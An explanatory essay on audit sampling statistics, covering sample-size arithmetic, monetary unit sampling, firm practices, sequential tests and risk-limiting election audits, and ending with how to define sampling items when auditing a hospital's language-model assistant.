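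The rule also works backwards. If *n* items are checked and all are clean, the upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the sample at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n*. For clean samples of 60, 100 and 300, the rule gives upper bounds of 5, 3 and 1 per cent, while a McGraw Hill table with figures from the American institute's guide gives 4.9, 3.0 and 1.0. The rule is a little too cautious for small samples. For 20 clean items, it gives 15 per cent and the table gives 14. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90 per cent confidence and 4.6 for 99 per cent.

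If the bank reads 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing wrong, its upper bound on the share of bad conversations is 1 per cent. With a million conversations a month, that still allows for 10,000 bad ones. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many checks, which becomes a serious problem when the failures that matter are very rare.

### Why population size hardly matters

The formula doesn't include the population size, so 59 invoices are enough whether the company paid 10,000 or 10 million, as long as the auditor draws them at random and cares about the failure *rate*.

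Size does make a difference when the population is small, because the auditor does not put an invoice back after checking it. Suppose there are only 100 invoices and five of them lack approval. If the auditor checks 45, the sample is clean only if all five bad invoices are among the 55 left unchecked. The chance that the first bad invoice is among them is 55 in 100. If it is, 54 of the other 99 invoices are also unchecked, so the chance for the second is 54 in 99, and so on:

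55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96 = 0.046

That is just within the allowed risk of 5 per cent. With 44 checks, the same calculation starts at 56/100 and comes to 0.051, which is just over the limit. The auditor therefore has to check 45 of the 100.

If 5 per cent of the items are bad in each case, the same calculation gives 51 checks for a population of 200, 56 for 500, 57 for 1,000, and 59 for both 10,000 and ten million.

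In the small population, each good invoice the auditor removes raises the error rate among the rest. After 44 clean checks, the five bad invoices are among only 56, so the next check has an 8.9 per cent chance of finding one. Removing 58 good invoices from ten million leaves the rate at almost exactly 5 per cent, so the fifty-ninth check has about the same chance of finding a bad invoice as the first. The AICPA's guide suggests treating any population above 5,000 as infinite.

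This holds only when the limit is set as a rate. If the company could tolerate 500 unapproved invoices however many it paid, the limit would be 5 per cent of 10,000 invoices but only 0.005 per cent of ten million, and the auditor of the larger population would need to check nearly 60,000.

Auditors tend to reduce sample sizes for small populations by much more than the mathematics justifies. *Attribute Sampling* (HUD OIG, 2011), a guide from the inspector general of the US housing department, suggests checking at least 20 items in a population of 100 to 199. If five of 100 items are bad, a sample of 20 misses all of them 32 per cent of the time. For populations over 200, the guide asks for 90 or 95 per cent confidence. It calls the small-population figures minimums and leaves room for judgement, but an auditor who simply used them would be accepting a far weaker test for no statistical reason.

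### The price of allowing a failure

A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest checks but often rejects good populations. If only 1 per cent of the invoices lack approval, a sample of 59 will still include at least one unapproved invoice 45 per cent of the time.

The auditor can decide in advance to accept one failure. The chance of finding none or one has to stay within the allowed risk:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* *p* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ *a*

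The second term is the chance of exactly one failure, which could be any of the *n* items. At a 5 per cent tolerable rate and a 5 per cent allowed risk, the smallest sample that works is 93. Allowing one failure requires 34 more checks than allowing none. The sample sizes below are from AICPA's guide, and the last column follows from the binomial distribution.

| Failures allowed | Sample size | Chance of rejecting a population with a 1% failure rate |
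|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 7% |
| 4 | 181 | 4% |

Every row gives the same protection against a population at the 5 per cent limit. What the extra checks buy is a better chance that a good population passes. (The auditor has to choose the row before drawing the sample. Judging a failure that the plan did not allow for is a separate problem.)

Auditors choose between these rows by estimating the failure rate they expect, perhaps from last year's audit. AICPA's table lists a sample of 59 items if the auditor expects no failures, 93 at an expected rate of 1 per cent, 181 at 2 per cent and 361 at 3 per cent. The sample grows steeply because the auditor has to distinguish the expected rate from the tolerable one, and halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the sample required. The guide includes the largest figures only as illustrations,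 since checking that many items would rarely be worth the cost. An auditor who expects a rate at or above the tolerable one should skip the test and not rely on the control.

The allowed risk has a smaller effect on the sample size. With no failures expected and a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, cutting the risk from 10 to 5 per cent adds 14 items, and cutting it from 10 to 1 per cent adds 45.

The tolerable rate probably causes the most disagreement, because it is hard to decide what it should be and halving it doubles the sample. AICPA's guide suggests a rate of 2 to 7 per cent when an auditor plans "substantial reliance" on a control. At 95 per cent confidence with no failures expected, that means checking between 149 items (at 2 per cent) and 42 (at 7 per cent).

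### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

So far, a missing approval on a $50 invoice has counted as much as one on a $500,000 invoice. That is reasonable for testing whether staff follow a rule. But when the auditor wants to estimate the total error in dollars, it makes more sense to treat each dollar, rather than each invoice, as an item. Auditors call this monetary unit sampling.

Suppose customers owe a company $1 million, and the auditor can tolerate a misstatement of $50,000 with an allowed risk of 5 per cent. The auditor expects no errors.

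The auditor first looks up the reliability factor for the allowed risk. For a 5 per cent risk the factor is 3, as in the rule of three. The auditor then divides the tolerable misstatement by this factor to get the sampling interval, which is $50,000 / 3, or about $16,667. Dividing the balance by the interval gives 60 selections.

Next, the auditor picks a random starting point between 1 and 16,667, say 9,000. The auditor then goes down the customer list, keeping a running total of the debts, and selects whichever debt contains the 9,000th dollar, the 25,667th, the 42,334th, and so on to the end of the list.

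| Customer | Debt | Running total | Selected dollars in this debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,200 | $4,200 | None |
| B | $7,500 | $11,700 | 9,000th |
| C | $2,000 | $13,700 | None |
| D | $31,000 | $44,700 | 25,667th and 42,334th |
| E | $600 | $45,300 | None |

The auditor can't check a single dollar on its own, so they check the whole debt it belongs to. The AICPA's guide compares each selected dollar to a hook that snags the entire balance. Customer D's debt is selected twice but needs only one check, so the auditor may examine fewer than 60 debts. Any debt of at least $16,667 is certain to be selected, so the largest items don't need a separate rule. A debt of $5,000 has a 30 per cent chance of being selected.

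This is the same zero-failure calculation, with dollars in place of invoices. A misstatement of $50,000 is 5 per cent of $1 million, so the exact formula requires 59 selections and the shortcut gives 60. If all the selected debts are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the total is overstated by no more than $50,000.

If the auditor expects some errors, the interval must be smaller. The guide's approximate method multiplies the expected error by an expansion factor, 1.6 at this level of risk, and subtracts the result from the tolerable misstatement. An expected error of $10,000 reduces the tolerable misstatement by $16,000, to $34,000. The interval falls to $11,333 and the number of selections rises to about 88.

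The number of selections depends on the size of the balance but not on the number of customers. Sixty selections would be enough for 200 customers or 200,000. If customers owed $2 million and the tolerable misstatement stayed at $50,000, however, the auditor would need 120 selections, because $50,000 would be only 2.5 per cent of the total.

Like sorting by recorded amount, the method works badly for understated debts, which are less likely to be selected, and it cannot select debts missing from the records. This is a particular problem when testing what a company owes its suppliers. For that test, *Making sense of sampling*, from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, recommends that auditors concentrate on the suppliers with the most activity during the year and also look for missing bills after the year end.

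### Statistical and nonstatistical sampling

All the methods above are forms of statistical sampling, which requires selecting items at random and using probability theory to evaluate the result. If either is missing, the sampling is nonstatistical. For example, an auditor who calculates that 59 invoices are needed but pulls them from a drawer without using random numbers has taken a nonstatistical sample.

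The PCAOB's standard allows both statistical and nonstatistical sampling, and accepts that either can provide enough evidence. Statistical sampling costs more in training and design, but lets the auditor calculate the sampling risk. A nonstatistical sample should ordinarily be about as large as a well-designed statistical one, or larger, which seems right because leaving the risk uncalculated doesn't reduce it.

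AICPA's guide does not require auditors to compare a sample size chosen by judgment with one calculated statistically, but its fictional case of an auditor called Jones makes the comparison easy. After setting aside the five largest customer debts, Jones has $3.75 million left to sample from. Jones can tolerate an error of $130,000, expects about $35,000, and accepts a moderate risk. Using "experience and professional judgment", Jones decides on 110 customers. The monetary unit method with a 10 per cent risk gives 112.

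Jones's creators had the tables in front of them. The institute's 1955 study suggests that few real auditors are likely to come so close unaided.

### What audit firms do

The best-known recent evidence on large firms is *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015), which reports how sampling experts at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and two other international firms answered open-ended questions. The six firms were split equally between statistical and nonstatistical methods for tests of controls. For detailed tests of amounts, four emphasised statistical methods, mainly monetary unit sampling.

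Five firms gave figures for tests of controls. They nearly always planned for no failures, with confidence levels of mostly 90 to 95 per cent and tolerable failure rates of 5 to 10 per cent. Christensen and colleagues calculated a range of 22 to 59 items from these inputs, but did not count the items in actual audit files. One firm went as low as 60 per cent confidence, which Christensen and colleagues suggest could apply when the auditor gives no separate opinion on the company's controls. At that firm's tolerable rate of 10 per cent, 60 per cent confidence requires only nine items.

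Confidence levels for detailed tests varied much more, from 30 to 96 per cent. In the $1 million example, the lowest level requires about 7 selections and the highest about 64. The firm that gave the 30 per cent figure would use it when the risk of error was low and other tests of the same account were effective. The low figures therefore represent only part of the firm's confidence in the account, and an outsider can't judge them without knowing what else the auditor did.

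A newer review by the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, covers seven large firms. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023) reports that their samples for controls operating many times a day ranged from 10 to 60 items, though firms seldom used the extremes. It also reports that two firms let their auditors plan for one failure, which raised the sample from 25 items to 40. With a 10 per cent tolerable failure rate, both plans give about 92 or 93 per cent confidence, so the 15 extra items are roughly the right number to allow for one failure.

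The regulator also entered one scenario into all seven firms' sample-size calculators. The scenario had a balance of £31.5 million, a limit of £1.2 million, a significant risk of error and no other evidence. The calculators gave sample sizes from 71 to 79 items. Monetary unit sampling with a factor of 3 gives 79.

The seven answers agree much more closely than those from 1955. However, the FRC found that most of the firms had built their methods on the same American guide, so the answers are hardly independent. The scenario also fixed all the inputs that an auditor would normally have to judge. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the calculators do similar arithmetic, but it cannot show whether two auditors looking at the same company would enter the same numbers.

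According to the FRC, some firms struggled at first to explain how their methods for setting sample sizes followed from general statistical models, often because the methods were developed long ago. One firm did not base its samples for testing controls on a statistical model at all.

Smaller firms sometimes cap the sample size. According to ICAS's *FRC’s thematic review of audit sampling*, the Scottish accountants' institute regularly finds such caps on its monitoring visits, but large firms generally no longer allow them. If the calculation calls for 120 selections at 95 per cent confidence and the firm stops at 40, its confidence falls to about 63 per cent, and it becomes about seven times as likely to miss a misstatement at the limit.

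### Is 95 per cent reasonable?

These surveys do not show that "reasonable assurance" means 95 per cent confidence, partly because the percentage describes only one test. The UK standards do not define a confidence level, and the sampling standard, ISA 530, is not among the three that the IAASB has proposed to revise.

As with the invoices, 95 per cent confidence means only that the test would catch an error at the limit 95 per cent of the time. FRC's review describes it as a 95 per cent probability that the balance is not materially misstated, but calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely an error was before the test.

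Suppose one in ten balances of this kind is misstated by the tolerable amount, and the rest are correct and always pass. Out of 1,000 balances, the 900 correct ones and 5 of the 100 misstated ones pass, so a balance that passes has about a 99.4 per cent chance of being correct. If half the balances were misstated, the chance would be about 95 per cent. If nine in ten were misstated, it would be about 69 per cent.

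This is also why a low confidence level can be sensible. The UK firms generally required 90 to 95 per cent confidence for significant risks but only 33 to 50 per cent for low ones, counting all their evidence together. If one low-risk balance in 100 is wrong, a balance that passes a test with 33 per cent confidence has a 0.7 per cent chance of being wrong. If one significant-risk balance in five is wrong, a balance that passes a test with 95 per cent confidence has a 1.2 per cent chance. The low-risk balance is therefore less likely to be wrong despite the weaker test, but only if the auditor was right to call the risk low. In the audits it looked at, the FRC found poor records of such judgements, and several teams had checked too few items because they overestimated the assurance from their other evidence.

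The number of checks should also depend on the consequences of a mistake. In the earlier cost example, 59 checks would be the cheapest plan if missing the problem cost about $200,000, while at $1 million the cheapest plan was 90 checks, which corresponds to 99 per cent confidence. Most of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed used the same sampling methods and parameters for private companies as for companies with thousands of outside shareholders, although this reasoning suggests using larger samples for the latter.

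## Drawing the sample, counting the errors and knowing when to stop

A sample of 59 invoices limits the risk to the 5 per cent in the auditor's file only if the auditor draws them at random from all the company's invoices and stops at 59, and the checker never overlooks a missing approval. In practice, any of these conditions can fail, and the real risk is then higher.

### Ways to choose the items

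With simple random selection, the auditor numbers the invoices from 1 to 10,000 and has a computer pick 59 different numbers. Every possible set of 59 invoices is then equally likely to be chosen.

Systematic selection takes items at a fixed interval from a random starting point, as in monetary unit sampling. It works well unless the list has a pattern that matches the interval. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices in batches of twenty, and the clerk always forgets to get approval for the last invoice in a batch. An auditor who takes every twentieth invoice will find 50 unapproved invoices from one of the twenty possible starting points and none from the other nineteen, so the auditor will miss the problem 95 per cent of the time. With 50 invoices chosen at random, the auditor would miss it about 7 per cent of the time. The PCAOB allows several random starting points, but even five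 of them, each with an interval of 100, would miss it 77 per cent of the time. The auditor can avoid the problem by shuffling the list before selecting from it.

Stratified selection divides the population into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose the auditor has all 10,000 invoices, including 200 from a branch that keeps its records on paper. A random sample of 59 would include none of the branch's invoices about 30 per cent of the time, so the auditor draws 30 from the branch and 30 from everywhere else. Fifteen of the 30 branch invoices lack approval, and the rest of the sample is fine. This projects to 100 of the branch's 200 invoices, or 1 per cent of the company's total. Pooling the two samples would give a misleading failure rate of 25 per cent, because the branch supplied half the sample but only 2 per cent of the invoices. The PCAOB therefore has auditors project each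 group's errors separately and then add them up. The drawback is a smaller sample of everything else, as 30 clean invoices leave an upper bound of 9.6 per cent on the failure rate for the other 9,800.

In haphazard selection, an auditor picks items without any system and tries not to favour any of them. The PCAOB's standard allows this for tests of amounts. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allowed it for tests of controls, and only one of those five required a larger sample when it was used. Christensen and colleagues cite 2012 research by Hall and others as evidence that auditors may struggle to pick unbiased samples this way.

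Even a mild selection bias can make a clean sample much more likely. Suppose 5 per cent of the invoices lack approval, and each of those is half as likely to be picked as an approved one, perhaps because a file without an approval slip is thinner. Each pick then has a 2.6 per cent chance of being a failure, and a sample of 59 has a 22 per cent chance of containing none, compared with 4.8 per cent under random selection. The American institute's guide suggests that firms that penalise nonstatistical methods should add 10 to 50 per cent to the sample size. Adding 50 per cent here still leaves a 10 per cent chance of a clean sample, and reducing that to below 5 per cent would take 116 invoices. Nobody knows the size of the bias in advance, and a spreadsheet can pick random numbers in seconds, so it is hard to see why firms still allow haphazard selection when they have a numbered list.

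### Items that are missing

No sample from the ledger, however large, can reveal debts that the company left out of it, so the auditor has to sample from another source. The PCAOB gives the example of looking for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents and checking whether each shipment appears in the sales ledger.

In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved a general version of this point. They study software that selects items from a large collection for people to review, such as documents that might matter in a lawsuit. Reviewers who read only the selected documents cannot put any useful limit on how many relevant ones the software missed, even if they read them all, because the selected documents could be exactly the same whether it missed none or thousands.

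The reviewers have to sample the rejected documents instead. The number they must read is roughly proportional to the number of rejected documents divided by the number of missed documents they want to rule out. If the software rejected 20,000 documents and the reviewers want 95 per cent confidence that it missed fewer than 100 relevant ones, they need to read about 590 of those 20,000 and find none that are relevant.

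Unrecorded debts are harder for an auditor to find because there is no list of them to sample from. Auditors can check substitute sources, such as payments made after the year end, but these have gaps. Such payments can reveal a bill that the company paid in January, but not one that it still hasn't paid when the audit finishes.

Sometimes the auditor picks an item from the list and the company can't produce the document. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor testing a control should ordinarily count the missing item as a failure rather than pick another in its place. An auditor testing amounts can leave the item unexamined if treating it as wrong would not change the conclusion. Otherwise the auditor should consider other evidence, such as a copy from the supplier. The auditor also has to ask why the document is missing, since the reason may cast doubt on the managers' honesty.

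Replacing missing items is risky because failures may be more likely to go missing. Suppose staff pretend to have lost half of the unapproved invoices the auditor asks for, and the auditor replaces each one with another random invoice. If 5 per cent of all invoices lack approval, the chance of a clean sample of 59 is 22 per cent, the same as for the biased picker.

### From the sample to the whole population

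In an example from the PCAOB's standard, an auditor selects 50 items, every twentieth from a population of 1,000, and finds $3,000 of overstatements. Since the sample is one twentieth of the population, the auditor projects a total overstatement of 20 × $3,000, or $60,000. If the company corrects the errors in the sample, an estimated $57,000 of error remains in the unchecked items.

The auditor adds this projection to any errors found among the items checked in full and compares the total with the tolerable misstatement. If that limit is $50,000, this account exceeds it. Even a total below the limit may not be good enough, because the sample might have understated the problem. For a $1 million account with a $50,000 limit, the PCAOB suggests that a projection of $10,000 can leave an acceptably low sampling risk, while a projection close to $50,000 may not.

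Multiplying by 20 works best if errors are about the same size on large and small items. If larger items have larger errors, it makes more sense to project the error as a share of the money checked. Suppose the population totals $1 million and the 50 sampled items total $40,000. The $3,000 of error is then 7.5 per cent of the money checked, which projects to $75,000. The firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues mostly mentioned these two methods, and one firm calculated both and used the larger result. Several experts said that audit teams have trouble with projection. One said that teams sometimes ignore a small error in the sample because they don't realise how large it becomes when projected.

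For failure rates, the auditor also needs an upper bound. After one failure in 60 items, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a sample of 60 would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing one failure or none. The bounds below are from the McGraw Hill table, and the last column follows from the binomial distribution.

| Failures in 60 items | Failure rate in the sample | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Chance of so few failures if the true rate is 5% |
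|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 19% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.2% | 42% |

The PCAOB's illustration covers samples with no failures and samples with two or more, but not a sample with exactly one. One failure is too many to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is within a tolerable rate of 5 per cent. This result is easy to misread as a pass because only 1.7 per cent of the sample failed.

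Some auditors avoid the problem by calling an error an anomaly, or one-off, and leaving it out of the projection. ISA 530 allows this only in extremely rare circumstances, and only if the auditor is highly certain that the error is not representative. The firms' policies varied. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that it prohibits the practice. An expert at another said it happens less than half the time when auditors sample amounts, and that the audit team doesn't have to consult anyone else about it.

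Almost every error has a unique explanation. Suppose 1,000 invoices contain 20 errors, each with a different cause. A sample of 50 will include one of them on average. The auditor investigates and learns that a temporary clerk misread a handwritten 7 on her only day at the company, so the mistake can't happen again. That may be true, but the other 19 errors are still there. If the clerk's mistake had been the only error, the sample would have had a 1 in 20 chance of including it.

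An auditor who believes the explanation can check every invoice the clerk entered that day and count those errors at their actual size. The auditor still needs evidence about the remaining invoices.

### When the checker misses failures

The zero-failure formula assumes that the checker recognises every failure in the sample. If the checker catches only a share *s* of them, a random item has a chance of *s* × *p* of showing up as a failure, and the condition for a clean sample becomes

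(1 − *sp*)ⁿ ≤ *a*

With *s* at 80 per cent and a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, *sp* is 4 per cent, and the auditor needs 74 invoices instead of 59. If the checker catches only half of the failures, the auditor needs 119. Sixty apparently clean items give an upper bound of 4.9 per cent with a perfect checker and about 6.1 per cent (4.9 divided by 0.8) with one who catches 80 per cent of failures.

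The auditor can estimate *s* by planting known failures. The bank from the earlier examples could mix 20 bad conversations into those its staff review. If they catch 16, the estimate is 80 per cent. But 20 is a small sample, and staff who really catch only 60 per cent would catch 16 or more about 5 per cent of the time. A cautious bank would assume a rate of 60 per cent and review 99 conversations. The estimate of *s* and the review can each go wrong 5 per cent of the time, so the combined confidence is at least 90 per cent, not 95. The method is the same if a language model reviews the conversations.

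Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the estimate of *s* too high. The checker may also be unable to detect some failures at all. For example, a checker who looks only at paperwork has an *s* of zero for an invented supplier whose paperwork is perfect, so enlarging the sample won't help.

### Adding to a sample after a bad result

An auditor who finds one failure in 59 invoices may want to check more. Two of the firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues let auditors double the sample and accept the control if no more failures turn up.

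Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per cent. The original sample of 59 invoices contains no failures 4.8 per cent of the time. It contains exactly one failure 15.1 per cent of the time (59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁸), and in 4.8 per cent of those cases the next 59 invoices contain none. That adds 0.7 percentage points, so the control now passes 5.6 per cent of the time, above the 5 per cent risk the auditor allows.

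The increase is small, and the extra checks help if the true error rate is only 1 per cent, raising the chance of passing from 55 to 73 per cent. The mistake is to choose a sample size meant for a single sample and then draw a second. An auditor who planned for this could use two stages of 61 invoices, which would keep the risk just below 5 per cent.

The risk grows quickly if the auditor has no plan. Suppose an auditor draws a new set of 59 whenever the last one contains a failure, ignores the old failures, and accepts the control as soon as a set has none. A control with a true failure rate of 5 per cent will pass within five sets 22 per cent of the time, and is almost certain to pass if the auditor keeps drawing.

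Auditors at another of the surveyed firms expect that a larger sample would turn up more failures, so they usually change their tests of the amounts instead of expanding the sample. That takes more work if the control was fine, but it doesn't let a bad control pass on a second round of testing.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Some statistical methods let an auditor look at the results after every item and stop at any time. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) briefly explains why it works.

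To use it on the invoices, the auditor compares two possible rates of unapproved invoices, the tolerable rate of 5 per cent and the expected rate of 1 per cent. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each invoice. An approved invoice is slightly more likely if the rate is 1 per cent, so the auditor multiplies the score by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.042. An unapproved invoice is five times as likely if the rate is 5 per cent, so the auditor multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. The auditor accepts the control if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the allowed risk of 5 per cent.

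The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01 / 0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

so the game is fair, and the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game, because otherwise the average outcome would be more than $1. This result is known as Ville's inequality. It covers the whole game, however long it lasts, so the auditor can check the score as often as they like. If the true failure rate is above 5 per cent, the game is worse than fair and the chance is lower still.

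The auditor pays for this freedom with a larger sample:

| Failures found | Items needed if the auditor planned for that number | Items needed with Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

In the middle column, the auditor has to choose a row before starting. With Wald's test, the auditor can begin without choosing a row and do about 40 more checks for each failure. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the control will pass after about 120 invoices on average. The auditor should also set a maximum number of checks, because a control with a high failure rate may never pass. Giving up at the maximum doesn't increase the chance of wrongly accepting the control.

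Wald's test is the most efficient of its type if the auditor's guess of 1 per cent is exactly right, but it can be very slow if the guess is wrong. Newer tests let the auditor change the guess along the way. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, treat the choice as a bet. Before each item, the gambler uses the results from all the earlier items to decide how much of the money to stake. The game remains fair as long as the gambler places the bet before seeing the next item.

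### How election officials check a result

Wald's test is also the basis of the simplest method for a risk-limiting audit, in which election officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots to check who won. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Stark defines the outcome as who won, not the exact vote totals, which he considers practically impossible to get perfectly right.

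Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026. The audit included the US Senate race, which James Talarico had won by 12 percentage points, according to Radcliffe (2026) in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to start the random selection.

The Texas Secretary of State's training slides, *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026), describe the procedure. Each county prepares a ballot manifest, which lists every batch of ballots and serves as the sampling frame. A computer program uses a random starting number, called a seed, to produce a list of ballot numbers. In the slides' example, the program picks ballot 538 of 6,625, which is in a batch from early voting at a library. Local officials open the right container, find that ballot and record the voter's choices. The state then calculates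 the risk. If it is still above the limit, the state draws more ballots and the process repeats.

Rolling dice produces a seed that nobody can predict. If the counties finish their manifests before the roll, a cheat can't know which ballots won't be inspected. Anyone who knows the seed can rerun the program to check the list of selected ballots.

The calculation is easiest to follow in BRAVO, a method that Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012. It compares the reported result with a tie. Ignoring minor candidates, a 12-point win means 56 per cent for the winner and 44 per cent for the loser. Each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 0.56 / 0.5, or 1.12, and each ballot for the loser by 0.44 / 0.5, or 0.88. If the race was really a tie, the average multiplier is 1, so the score is not expected to grow. With a 5 per cent risk limit, the audit stops when the score reaches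 20.

If the ballots in the sample split exactly as reported, the score grows like this:

| Ballots sampled | For the winner | For the loser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 112 | 88 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 168 | 132 | 8.7 |
| 400 | 224 | 176 | 17.9 |

It reaches 20 after about 415 of the roughly ten million ballots in the race. As with the invoices, the size of the population hardly matters. But the sample grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a 2-point win would take about 15,000 ballots.

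The same calculation gives these figures for other margins:

| Winner's margin | Ballots needed if the sample splits as reported |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 66 |
| 5 points | about 2,400 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 |
| 0.2 points | about 1.5 million |

If five million people had voted in the closest of these races, it would make more sense to count all the ballots by hand.

These figures assume that officials update the score after every ballot. In practice, they retrieve many ballots in a round before deciding whether to stop. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020) showed that BRAVO is significantly less efficient when used this way, and proposed ATHENA, a set of stopping rules for audits that work in rounds.

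In February 2022, Rhode Island's election board piloted an audit of a single yes-or-no question in Providence, with a first round of 140 ballots. According to *PROVIDENCE* (2022), the audit would not have stopped after that round if officials had applied the BRAVO test only at the end of it. It would have stopped if they had applied the test after each ballot, in the order of selection, because the winner's votes passed the threshold earlier in the sample. Either rule limits the risk, but only if officials choose it before they see the ballots.

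BRAVO also has trouble when the reported winner really won but the reported margin is wrong. If the winner's true share is 52 per cent instead of the reported 56, the score tends to fall with each ballot, and the audit will probably end in a full hand count even though the outcome is correct. Stark's method, ALPHA, avoids this by updating the expected share from the ballots already seen. In some of his examples it needs about 100,000 times fewer ballots. Rivest (2017), in *ClipAudit*, proposed a simpler rule that doesn't use the reported margin at all. The audit stops when

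*a* − *b* ≥ *β*√(*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of sampled ballots for the winner and the loser. The constant *β* depends on the risk limit and the number of ballots cast. If *β* were 3, the winner would need a lead of 60 after 400 ballots or 90 after 900. For a single look at a 5 per cent risk limit, a *β* of about 1.64 would be enough, and the higher figure pays for looking repeatedly.

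If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the audit turns into a full hand count. Officials can also switch earlier. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) suggests setting a maximum sample size, after which officials count every ballot. If the reported winner lost, an audit with a 5 per cent risk limit has at least a 95 per cent chance of reaching the full count. A long audit is not wasteful in that case, because efficiency only matters when the reported outcome is right, as *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) points out.

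### Counting whole batches in Georgia

Georgia draws whole batches of ballots, counts them by hand and compares the totals with the machine count. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that the state's November 2026 audit covered 20 contests with a risk limit of 5 per cent. Officials examined 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. That is far more than the few hundred ballots that might be enough for one lopsided race, partly because the audit covered many contests and partly because ballots from one batch are not independent draws. A faulty scanner, for example, may have misread many ballots in the same batch, so the sampling error is closer to that of 600 independent draws than that of a million.

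In Georgia's 2024 audit of the presidential race, the hand count differed from the original machine totals in 61 of 442 batches, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). Officials described the differences as within the expected margin of error. People do make mistakes when they count by hand, but this explanation resembles an auditor's decision to call an error a one-off. It is safer to include every difference in the risk calculation, whatever its cause, and check whether the outcome still holds.

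A full hand count would remove the sampling risk, but in a 12-point race that risk is already small after a few hundred ballots. Radcliffe reports that the podcaster Joe Oltmann called for a full count in response to the Texas audit, writing that "A dice roll is not an audit", but the dice make the sample fair. The former CBS correspondent Lara Logan also wanted officials to check whether the voters were eligible, which is a separate question that neither a sample nor a full hand count would answer.

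Stark raises a more serious problem. A risk-limiting audit needs a trustworthy paper record of the votes, and he argues that machine-marked ballots don't provide one because they may not reflect what the voter intended. The machine could print the wrong name, and the voter might not notice. Verified Voting, a group that tracks American voting systems, lists Georgia as using such machines for all voters at its polling places. A full hand count there would remove the sampling risk, but it wouldn't show whether the machines had printed the votes correctly.

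## Deciding what counts as an item in a machine-learning system

The auditor of a machine-learning system has to decide what counts as an item before using any of the sampling arithmetic. Invoices, debts and ballots are already separate items that an auditor can list, number and check one at a time, but a machine-learning system has no such ready-made divisions.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer messages that patients send through its app. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, averaging five replies each. Patients ask about appointments, prescriptions, test results and symptoms. The assistant can book appointments and order repeat prescriptions, and it should pass anything urgent to a nurse. The hospital's board wants reasonable assurance that the assistant is safe, so the auditor must first decide what to count.

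### Why one test can be enough for ordinary software

If the assistant were ordinary software, the auditor might need very few tests. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 330* (2017), the British standard on responding to risks, an automated control "can be expected to function consistently" unless someone changes the program or the permanent data it uses. Once the control has been shown to work, the auditor may not need to test more cases. The auditor mainly needs to check whether anyone has changed it since, and can do so by testing the company's controls over its software.

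PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard on auditing internal controls, lets an auditor rely on last year's tests of an automated control if the auditor verifies that the control hasn't changed since it was last tested, and if the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective. PCAOB calls this benchmarking. An unchanged control can still fail. A program that calculates interest also depends on its table of rates, and a control designed for positive amounts may stop working when someone starts posting negative ones. The auditor still has to test the control again after a while.

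The shortcut works because people write programs that apply the same rule to many cases. A program that blocks unapproved invoices above $1,000 compares the invoice amount with $1,000 and looks for an approval code. If it blocks an unapproved invoice for $1,200, it will also block one for $1,300, because the same line of code handles both. An auditor can therefore run a few tests, one for each path through the code, instead of checking every invoice.

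A language model calculates each reply from billions of weights, with no line of code for chest pain, and nobody knows in advance which messages it will treat alike. It might pass "I have chest pain" to a nurse but answer "chest a bit tight since the gym" with advice about stretching. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) cites 2023 work by Ye and colleagues in which minor rewording, paraphrases or noise substantially changed the output of several models.

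COSO, an American committee that publishes a framework for companies' internal controls, makes a similar distinction. Its earlier guidance covered bots that follow fixed rules, whereas *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes generative AI as "probabilistic, not deterministic" and advises companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation. COSO also wants companies to control prompts and data connections as strictly as other system settings. A hospital that rewords the assistant's standing instructions has in effect changed the program, even if no programmer was involved.

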